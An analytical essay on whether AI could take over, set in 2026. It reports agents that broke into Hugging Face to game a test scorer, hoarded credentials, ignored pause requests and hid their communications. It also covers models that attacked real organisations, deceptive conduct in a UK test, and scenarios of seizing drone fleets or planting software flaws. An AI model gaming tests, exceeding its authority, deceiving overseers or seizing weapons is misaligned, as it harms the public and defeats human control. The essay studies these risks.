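The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among those 198. According to Willison (2026), who summarises the later independent investigation, the agents wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Early reports, including Fortune (2026), had described the break-in as a search for answers. OpenAI found that most of the agents already had the right answer but expected the program to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing.

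The breach provides some evidence about whether copies would cooperate. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents developed a cheat that worked across the test. They shared out work, and one agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Nobody had told them to organise themselves in this way. But OpenAI found that some agents got in each other's way or ignored requests to pause. A few refused to take part, and described the activity in their reasoning as unethical. One stopped because it had no authorisation to attack a real company, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead.

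Agents built mainly on a single model cooperated, but not all of them did, even when the aim was only a better test score. Karnofsky's scenario would need about 250,000 times as many agents to cooperate in a plan with much higher stakes.

The breach also shows that people can miss early signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings in the preceding weeks. In late May, an internal team noticed messages between agents. In early July, the security team repaired the affected system and wiped the messages without understanding what they meant, and within days the agents found a new way to communicate. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach only on July 20, a week after the main attack. OpenAI calculates that a monitoring system it was already using elsewhere would have raised the alarm more than a day before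 the agents got into Hugging Face.

Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale, since the agents had a reason to acquire more access even when pursuing only a test score. But they were still seeking a better score, which is very different from seeking lasting control over a society. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it began stopping the test runs, and it later locked away the model responsible for most of the activity.

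Outsiders have had only a limited chance to check this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry on OpenAI's premises that took six days in total and covered the period from June 26 to July 13. The agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters on July 19, after that period.

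### The breaches at Anthropic

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had been able to contact before publishing hadn't noticed anything.

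Anthropic had told these models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and had asked them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The computers they used were connected to the internet by mistake, so the models had internet access without escaping.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. The newest, an unreleased research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautiously suggests that more advanced models may behave better, but three unplanned incidents are far too few to establish that.

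In one episode, Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its software, but the email service required a phone number. The model tried several ways to get money for one, failed each time, and eventually found a free email service that didn't require a number. It sought resources because its task required them, which is the reasoning behind the second step of the takeover argument.

Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own or had copied itself elsewhere. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. That conclusion is convenient for the company, though it fits the facts better for the research model than for Opus 4.7, which attacked a system it had identified as real. The incidents show most clearly that a model can do harm outside its authority while trying to complete its assigned task, because it is wrong about what environment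 it is in.

### The British test

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in late July. It ran AI agents through a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

This time, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, so the agents had no barrier to break through. Among other things, they sent malicious files to real people and left behind accounts that later agents could use. In one sequence, Mythos 5 behaved in a sustained and possibly deceptive way towards a real person without specific instructions to do so. The institute's technical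 paper, quoted by Willison, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm.

About 8% of the runs included an unsanctioned action. This is a far higher share than Anthropic found, but the two figures aren't comparable because the institute ran a particular challenge with internet access, while Anthropic searched a very large collection of different tests. Neither figure measures how often commercial products behave this way. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that the models the institute tested were not on sale in that form, and the institute asked readers to interpret the results "with caution and nuance".

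Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". The comparison fits because a genie in a story grants the wish by means the wisher would never have accepted. The deception in the British test is more worrying than a misunderstanding about the test's limits, because a takeover would require the ability to deceive people. But the agents used deception to solve the challenge they had been set, and showed no sign of seeking power beyond it.

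### What the agents were after

By May 2026, the research organisation METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In some, the agents faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach and whose estimates Karnofsky had used, is among those who take it most seriously. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last one people get. Someone can share her concern without believing that the agents wanted to take over, because agents that will break into a company for a test score might do much worse for a more ambitious goal, and later models will be more capable.

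The incidents can't show whether any AI already has such a goal. If Karnofsky is right that a power-seeking AI would do best to behave well and wait, it would be unlikely to reveal itself through noisy break-ins during a test. METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data. They could then test whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances and investigate what in its training led it to act as it did.

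## Would such an AI still need robots?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on computers that people power, cool and repair. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, considers this dependence a serious weakness in the idea of a takeover by software alone. In an essay for his newsletter, Understanding AI, he argued that controlling the world takes workers, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. He pointed out that few if any robots had the dexterity to repair an overhead power line or an underground fibre-optic cable, or to replace a failing server.

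Ajeya Cotra takes the possibility of takeover much more seriously than Lee does, but agrees with him about the present. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, she writes that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still reduce its output to zero. Tractors and combine harvesters greatly increase what farmers can produce, but without farmers they would stand idle.

### From a failed transformer to a halted data centre

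Suppose an AI runs in a data centre that draws its power through a large transformer, which lowers the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use. Then the transformer fails.

1. Automatic switches isolate the transformer in a fraction of a second. Batteries keep the servers running until diesel generators start. Nobody has to touch anything.
2. A well-designed site has a second transformer and can carry on. Suppose, though, that the second one is out of service for maintenance. The site then depends on its generators, which often have fuel for only a day or two. After that, somebody has to drive a tanker to the gate and connect the hose.
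3. Meanwhile, the AI can read the sensors and work out what probably went wrong. A crew still has to take oil samples, test the windings and open the tank if a repair looks possible.
4. If the windings have burned out, the site needs a replacement. A large transformer can weigh more than 100 tonnes, so moving it takes a special vehicle, a crane and people who know how to use them.
5. If there is no spare, a factory has to build one, which can take years. Its workers wind the copper coils largely by hand, using metal that other people mined and refined.

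Without a fuel delivery, the data centre halts when its diesel runs out, long before a new transformer could arrive. Software could handle the first few minutes by itself, and after that it could place the orders and schedule the crews. But people or robots would have to do the physical work, starting with delivering the diesel.

An AI that expected trouble could prepare by running copies of itself at several sites, buying spare transformers, or choosing a site with its own solar panels and batteries, which can work for long periods without maintenance. These precautions would only delay failure, because panels, batteries and chips all eventually wear out.

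Repairing the grid is especially hard to automate. Steel for Fuel's newsletter article *On linemen, robots, hands, and brains* compares power line workers to plumbers, since both need very fine control of their hands and work in messy places where there are more exceptions than rules. The writer believes robots that can do these jobs are several major advances away, though this is one person's opinion rather than a measurement.

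### How many people does an AI need?

In a January 2026 Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra proposed a strict test of self-sufficiency for AI systems. They pass if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. She wrote that AI might pass this test within five years and was more likely than not to pass it within ten.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of this within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen. Their views of the present are much closer. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee did not dispute this. She would like someone to map the whole chain of production, record which jobs people do and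 which robots do, and track how many people the AI systems could lose without being affected.

That number could fall a long way before it reached zero. Cotra imagines an intermediate stage with millions of robots and only thousands of people, who do the odd jobs that the robots can't. Lee thinks thousands would be too few, because the odd jobs are scattered around the world. Somebody has to be at a mine in Chile when a job there needs a person, and others have to climb telephone poles or move through crawl spaces to connect cables. Even if robots did 99% of the work, the last 1% would still require a person in each of those places.

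Some workers are also hard to replace because of what they know. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that are hard to learn from a book.

Cotra answers that companies have a commercial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by reading and experimenting. The first answer is persuasive for chip factories, which can't keep up with demand, but less so for the many obscure suppliers further up the chain, where automation would earn less. An AI that had to relearn chipmaking by trial and error would need to succeed before its existing chips wore out.

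### Paying people, forcing them, or waiting

An AI could get people to do this work by paying, deceiving or threatening them, as in the scenarios without robots, and people already do most of it for wages. A reader of Lee's essay gave the example of an Amazon warehouse, where the staff pack whatever the software lists. Someone who controlled that software could send goods almost anywhere without the packers noticing.

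This would become harder once people knew that an AI had seized power. Some crews would refuse to work. The AI would have to pay or force tens of millions of people across the world to work, and it would probably need other people to guard them. A smaller workforce would make this much easier. Cotra says a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people.

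The AI could also wait for more robots to be built. Yudkowsky and Soares, on their If Anyone Builds It website, write that the longer AI takes to become smart, the more robots there will be for it to take over. They also think AI companies might put their models in charge of fleets of robots without being tricked into it. Waiting is risky for the AI because its developer may replace it first. But if it can wait, the obstacle Lee raises would only delay a takeover.

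The delay protects people best against an AI that wants to survive and understands what it needs. Cotra notes that an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. An AI that didn't care about its own survival, or wrongly believed it could manage alone, might attack anyway.

### Gaining power, holding it and surviving alone

Whether an AI needs robots depends on what it is trying to do. It might gain power through money, persuasion and hacking alone. Robots would matter at this stage mainly if it had to defeat an army, in which case they would have to be armed or able to use weapons.

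Lee doubts that an AI could build such a force in secret. In the discussion under his essay, he argued that even an AI with a trillion dollars and the virtual labour of a million workers would need a permit for a large factory almost everywhere in the developed world, and that local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would probably realise what they were building, and some would report it. A remote island would need a port and an airport before construction could begin, and governments would notice the deliveries. Small workshops could make small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war.

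This is a good argument against the scenario of a secret robot army, but a much weaker one against scenarios where an AI takes control of weapons a government has already bought, or runs a legal arms company for a government that trusts it.

Once in power, the AI would have to stop people from taking that power back. Human rulers do this with police and soldiers, and an AI could in principle do the same. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could keep firm control of the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Lee describes a version in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions, and people wear cameras and get exact instructions through earpieces. He thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could replace the people, though he doubts anyone would put up with it.

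The workers in that society would have some leverage, because they could go on strike or sabotage the machines. But they would also depend on the power grid, which supplies hospitals and water pumps as well as data centres, so their best option would be to disconnect only the data centres. The AI would need guards to stop them. These could be people, but armed robots would be useful if the AI feared that human guards would change sides.

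Surviving without people is the only one of these tasks that clearly requires robots or some equivalent technology. Cotra suggests that a superintelligent AI might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades. Whatever form the machines took, they would need to mine, build and repair, but they wouldn't need weapons if there were nobody left to fight.

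### Would repair robots matter more than armed ones?

If a pandemic killed everyone, an AI would need repair and factory robots more than armed ones to keep running. An AI that controlled a million armed drones and no other machines would shut down when its power supply failed, because the drones couldn't repair equipment such as transformers. An AI that controlled a million unarmed robots able to repair power lines, replace servers and build more robots might keep running.

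The comparison would be less clear if people were alive and hostile, because they could smash the repair robots or cut the power to the factories that make them. Armed drones could protect the machines or force people to do the repairs. Forced labour would be most practical if the AI needed only a few hundred people in a few places, which would require extensive automation beforehand. Even then, the armed robots would be useful because other machines were already doing most of the work.

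In response to Lee's essay, one reader proposed banning robots with human-level dexterity while allowing "big and clunky" military ones, which could destroy things but couldn't fully maintain themselves. The reader argued that inspectors could spot a dexterous robot more easily than a hidden internet connection, though the ban would have a huge economic cost. The ban would preserve the need for human labour as a safeguard, but would do little to stop an AI or a group of people from using the clunky robots to seize power.

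The distinction between repair robots and armed robots may not last. A robot with hands good enough to replace a server could probably pick up a rifle, and Foundation already plans to arm the humanoid it tested carrying cargo in Ukraine. A factory full of repair robots would also attract less suspicion than one full of weapons. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own production because automation would be faster and cheaper. If she is right, an AI's owners would buy the machines it needs, so it wouldn't have to build them in secret.

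### How many robots could factories make?

Robots with arms and legs are currently rare. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, compared with 16 million drones. Drones, the robots best suited to an army, are therefore far more common than humanoids, which are best suited to general repair work.

Humanoid robot production has been doubling every six months, and at that rate output would reach about 64,000 in 2026. Denain and Rivière, of the research institute Epoch AI, warn against relying on this trend because it starts from a tiny base. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since the machines can do little useful work.

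They also looked at which parts would run out first if demand surged. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful. The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A typical humanoid in their model needs six reducers of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. That is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. Very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot.

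If a breakthrough at the end of 2027 let humanoid robots do most manual work, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories as large as Tesla's plant in Texas, with roughly 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. An AI that wanted to replace human workers would therefore first need many of them to build and run the factories. However, Denain and Rivière assume that human managers run the expansion, and they largely leave out the possibility of robots building more robots, so a capable AI might do better.

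*How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025) suggests a much faster expansion, in which converted car factories could make a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, based this estimate on weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If half of that capacity went into robots weighing 80 kilograms, it would produce about 840 million of them. But weight is a poor guide to how many robots a car factory could make, because a robot needs dozens of precision joints that a car doesn't have. Todd acknowledges that some part, such as a sensor, could hold production back, and that growth would take much longer without the car factories.

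Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. Even under Denain and Rivière's slower forecast, that many robots could exist within a few years of a breakthrough. Lee expects a much larger number, 100 million or a billion affordable robots, to take 10 to 20 years from a fully capable prototype.

### What would a robot cost to run?

Todd also estimates the hourly cost of a humanoid. In January 2025, a robot cost about $100,000. If it worked day and night for three years, the hardware would cost about $3.80 an hour. Maintenance would cost roughly the same, electricity about 3 cents, and running the AI as much as $10. These figures add up to nearly $18 an hour.

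Todd expects the hourly cost of a robot to fall below $1, and perhaps below 20 cents. If each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, as happened with solar power, ten doublings would lower a robot's price to about $10,000 and its hardware cost to about 40 cents an hour. He also assumes that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which would make the cost of running the AI negligible within six years.

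The calculation depends heavily on the robot running nonstop for three years. If a $10,000 robot wore out after three months, the hardware alone would cost about $4.60 an hour. Lee's main doubts are about durability. He argues that a robot would not be economically viable if it had to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow had failed.

Lee's example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch at about four miles an hour. He saw them working well at a university and wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Six years later the company was much larger, but the robots were still not everywhere. They had needed no major hardware breakthrough, and Lee suspects that maintenance, repairs and thin profit margins slowed their spread.

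Cheap robots could have enormous economic effects if they could replace workers, because robots would build factories that make more robots. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, in a standard growth model the economy would grow by 30% a year, doubling about every two and a half years, once general-purpose robots cost less than $10,000. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate that the physical output of a fully automated economy would double roughly every year.

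In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a paper from the Oxford research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI to start by directing human workers, with robot factories that run by themselves coming later. They argue that energy would probably limit the number of robots before raw materials did. 80,000 Hours reports their estimate that 5% of solar energy could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body.

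These growth estimates assume that robots can do nearly everything a worker can, which is the point in dispute. 80,000 Hours accepts that the feedback loop might never start if robots still can't do enough tasks, or if people don't let them do those tasks. The earlier example of the burned-out transformer shows that a few missing skills could matter a great deal.

### The trouble with hands

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Fortune, 2025). In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he predicts that investors' billions will not make today's humanoids dexterous. Touch is a large part of the difficulty. People can feel how hard they are squeezing an object and adjust their grip at once, but robots lack sensors that could record similar information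 for an AI to learn from.

In September 2025, Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with the view of Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who had called it "a few-years-away problem" that March. Nvidia sells chips to robot makers, so Huang has a commercial reason for optimism. Brooks expects plenty of humanoid robots in 15 years, but he thinks they will look like neither people nor today's humanoids.

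Some evidence supports his doubts. Factories often want equipment that works 99.99% of the time, because a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, the humanoid maker Agility has reached this level in specific applications, but not with a robot doing many different jobs. Humanoids are also slow. According to The Robot Report, the best sort about 1,000 parcels an hour in controlled demonstrations, while specialised machines handle between 1,300 and nearly 3,000.

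Lee therefore expects companies to keep buying specialised robots and hiring people for the remaining work. If he is right, factories could become 99% automated without making an AI self-sufficient. He would change his mind if the number of humanoid robots rose quickly, even if their hands were poor, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

Cotra suspects that robots are limited mainly by their software rather than their hardware. Self-driving cars can't see exactly as people do, but they make up for it with laser and radar sensors, and other sensors might make up for robots' poor sense of touch. Denain and Rivière report that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers by improving the software. If Cotra is right, better AI could make many existing robots useful without new hardware. That would shorten the period in which an AI capable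 of taking over still needed people.

### Language models at the controls

In 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment called Project Fetch to see how much its Claude model could help people program a robot. Eight employees with little robotics experience formed two teams of four, and each team had to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Both teams began with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, read its sensors and write software to make it find and retrieve the ball by itself.

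The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the Claude team took about half as long. Only the Claude team made much progress towards a robot that worked by itself, though its robot still couldn't quite fetch the ball. There was only one team in each condition, so differences between the people could explain some of the gap. Claude mostly helped with connections and code, which suggests that general-purpose AI can make robots easier to program before it can run them well.

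In another 2025 experiment, Butter-Bench, the AI-testing company Andon Labs had language models direct a robot vacuum cleaner through the steps of bringing someone butter, such as finding the right package and noticing if the person had moved. The best models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models struggled most with planning movements over several steps and understanding what the person expected.

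Newer models may do much better. But these models failed most of the test even though the vacuum cleaner worked on a flat floor and had no hands, so they didn't have to deal with the problems of touch and grip that worry Brooks.

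## Do armed robots make a takeover by a general-purpose AI easier?

A general-purpose AI could command a fleet of armed drones even if it would be a poor pilot, as a language model that can't direct a vacuum cleaner would be. It could leave the flying to narrow software and decide only where the drones go and what they look for. If it were trying to take over, the fleet would give it weapons that it would otherwise have to buy, borrow or invent. How much this helped would depend on whether the AI could get control of the fleet, and on how well its takeover attempt would have gone without one.

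A general-purpose AI could get control of armed robots in three ways. A military might put it in command of them, it might take over their software, or it might help to design and build them.

### A military puts the AI in command

In this case the AI's owners have given it access, so it doesn't have to break into anything. In Karnofsky's scenario, for example, the AI systems defend their headquarters with military equipment.

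Defence contractors already have command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Fujimoto and Benz think it likely that militaries will add frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to such software. They also describe Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's strategy for connecting its forces. Its three parts are "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is used mainly in "make sense", where it sorts and interprets incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the strategy's five priorities is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same plan.

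An AI that only interpreted information could be dangerous even without authority to fire. Suppose a model summarises drone video for a general who approves every strike. If it described a column of loyal troops as an enemy unit, the general might order the attack himself. He could catch the lie if he also had radio reports from the troops. Without them, he would be in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down a British jet.

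Simulations give some reason to doubt that models would follow orders. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 language models, including GPT-4o and o1. In simulations, the models deceived people and took catastrophic actions without being told to, and they disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. Better reasoning didn't reduce the problem. These models are now old, and a model that disobeys an order in a simulation isn't necessarily seeking power. But a commander needs a model to hold fire when ordered to, whether or not it seeks power.

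### The AI takes over the software

Turchin considers the possibility that hackers seize a robotic army, perhaps along with self-driving cars, aircraft and household robots. A general-purpose AI could carry out such a hack.

A fleet of drones would be a more attractive target for an AI than a human army because drones are more alike. 100,000 drones of one type may run the same software and take orders from the same command system, so a single security failure could affect all of them. To get 100,000 soldiers to change sides, the AI would have to win over or deceive a great many people, any of whom could refuse or report it.

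Real drone fleets are harder for an AI to seize. An army may own drones from dozens of makers and store them without batteries or explosives. People have to load and launch them, as they do in Ukraine. Drones that ignore radio signals during an attack are also hard to hijack in flight, though their owners can't recall them either. The AI's best opportunity would be before launch, when the drones receive their software and instructions.

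Turchin mentions simple restrictions that could make autonomous drones safer, such as switching off after ten hours or staying inside a defined area. These would limit the damage from an accident, but would help less against an intruder that could rewrite the drone's software, unless the restrictions were somewhere the intruder couldn't change them.

The break-ins of 2026 showed that AI agents can get into the computers of real organisations, but they are not evidence that an agent could take over a weapon system. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* describes a disputed WIRED report from October 2026 that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal AI coding agent to an unclassified Pentagon network. The agent reportedly ran there for about two months and appears to have sent passwords to an outside website. Accenture says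 an independent investigation found the allegations without merit.

If WIRED's account is right, someone with access connected the agent, so it did not have to hack its way in. That would be a more ordinary danger than a sophisticated cyberattack, and better encryption would do little to prevent it. The Pentagon keeps its classified networks physically separate from outside ones, and there is no evidence that the agent reached them.

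### The AI helps to build the fleet

An AI could also help create a fleet years before using it. Turchin argues that the largest part of engineering costs is human work designing and programming new devices, so automating that work would make drones cheaper. He expects further savings from robotic factories, printed parts and factories that can make some of the equipment for new factories.

Companies already use general-purpose AI in defence production. Contractors supply the US government with products that contain Claude or that they made with its help, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court does not say whether any of these products are weapons.

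Using AI to design armed robots more cheaply would increase the danger even if that AI behaved perfectly, because governments could afford more robots and a different AI might later take control of them.

A misaligned AI could hide a flaw in the drones' software for later use. It would have to get the flaw past human reviewers, testing and perhaps other AI systems. The AI would probably also need a successor with the same goals to exploit the flaw, because armies keep weapons for decades and AI companies replace their models within months.

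### What militaries use general-purpose models for

The evidence from late 2026 is mostly about the United States. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. That July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

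In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude. The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon was using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Al Jazeera reported that American forces also used it in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

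None of these accounts describes a general-purpose model that selects and attacks targets by itself. But planning an operation is much closer to commanding it than writing emails is. A planning model that people trust can influence which targets they consider, even if they make every final decision.

The Pentagon has since replaced Claude in most of this work. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other companies' models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the move was already complete for Maven, a system that Palantir supplies to the military, where users now had newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

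Everyday use is more limited. At least some officials were still using a chatbot that could answer questions but not act. One told Vincent that GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, couldn't be used to build agents and had no access to the official's inbox. At home, the same official could use Claude to do four hours of government work in 20 minutes. A Navy photograph from July shows the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors to build agents, so other staff may have had better tools.

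### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon replaced Claude because of a dispute over who decides what a military AI may do. In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all of them except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

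Anthropic does not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei wrote that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. He objected that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that the necessary guardrails did not exist. He said the department had not accepted the company's offer to work with it on reliability.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that the military wanted to use AI to develop autonomous weapons without human involvement, DW reports. But he insisted on access for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and said Anthropic's refusal could jeopardise military operations. The government later argued in court that the restrictions created uncertainty about how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks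 Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

Officially, neither the department nor the company wanted Claude to run a fully autonomous weapon in early 2026. They disagreed about whether a private company could prohibit it. This matters because American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, so a contract for all lawful uses would let the department later decide to use Claude in one without asking the company.

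At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never have a veto over the department. He threatened either to designate the company a supply chain risk, which would keep its products out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

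The company challenged both designations and has won one case and lost the other:

- **California.** On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that one designation was unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment. She also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.
- **Washington, D.C.** On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". It held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

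The second ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but not out of the rest of the government. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

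That same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions are broader than the two restrictions in Lin's order. Lin treats it as undisputed that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions.

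Both cases showed how little a developer may control or see after a military adopts its model, though neither court decided whether a language model is reliable enough to command weapons. Anthropic restricted military use only by contract. It had no technical means of enforcing those restrictions and could not directly see what the department did with Claude. A monitoring program in Claude Gov scored the risk of each request, but it couldn't block requests, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. If a model in such a system began to misbehave, the military would have to notice without the developer's help.

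The appeals court worried about the developer's influence before that point. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. But every AI developer trains its models, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

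Training could also give a model harmful goals without anyone at the company intending it. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT or Grok doesn't remove that possibility. Using several models might reduce the danger, because a single misaligned model would control less of the system and the others might expose its mistakes. Michael favours several suppliers mainly so that the Pentagon doesn't depend on one that falls behind.

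### Would a more capable AI need the weapons?

Even if an AI could take control of a fleet, it might have little use for one. Turchin says that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom assume a superintelligence could create its own military infrastructure by solving protein folding. Proteins are chains of small molecules, and the shape a chain folds into largely determines what the protein does. An AI that understood this well enough might design proteins that worked as tiny machines, and use them to build more powerful machines.

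Turchin replies that this is only an assumption. He thinks a "young AI", his term for a mild superintelligence, might not have time to solve protein folding and would use existing military equipment instead. It might be in a hurry because its developer was about to replace it or a rival system was catching up.

In 2020, the narrow AI system AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins with high accuracy, but this did not give anyone a new military infrastructure, so protein folding is no longer a good test of this argument. Designing working molecular machines and then making them in a laboratory are further steps. This supports Turchin's view that an early AI might find it quicker to use existing weapons, though it doesn't show that a much more capable AI would fail at the later steps.

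Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. The superhuman AI they describe works through a biological laboratory, and it might even avoid using armed drones, because moving thousands of them would alert the people it was trying to surprise.

The two claims are compatible because they describe AI systems of different ability. A weak AI with a fleet might kill many people but couldn't gain lasting control. A very strong AI could probably seize the fleet easily but would gain little from it. Existing weapons would matter most to an AI between these extremes, which could use an army but not invent a substitute.

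Nobody knows how long AI would stay in that middle range. If it passed through within months, there would be little time in which a fleet could determine whether a takeover succeeded. If it took ten years, governments would have time to build larger fleets and give AI more authority over them. People who think an AI might try to take over therefore have more reason to worry about this combination if they expect slow progress in AI than if they expect a sudden leap to superintelligence.

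### An example with invented numbers

The chance that an AI takes over is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Situation | Chance of an attempt | Success without a fleet | Success with a fleet | Total risk without a fleet | Total risk with a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that needs weapons | 10% | 20% | 40% | 2% | 4% |
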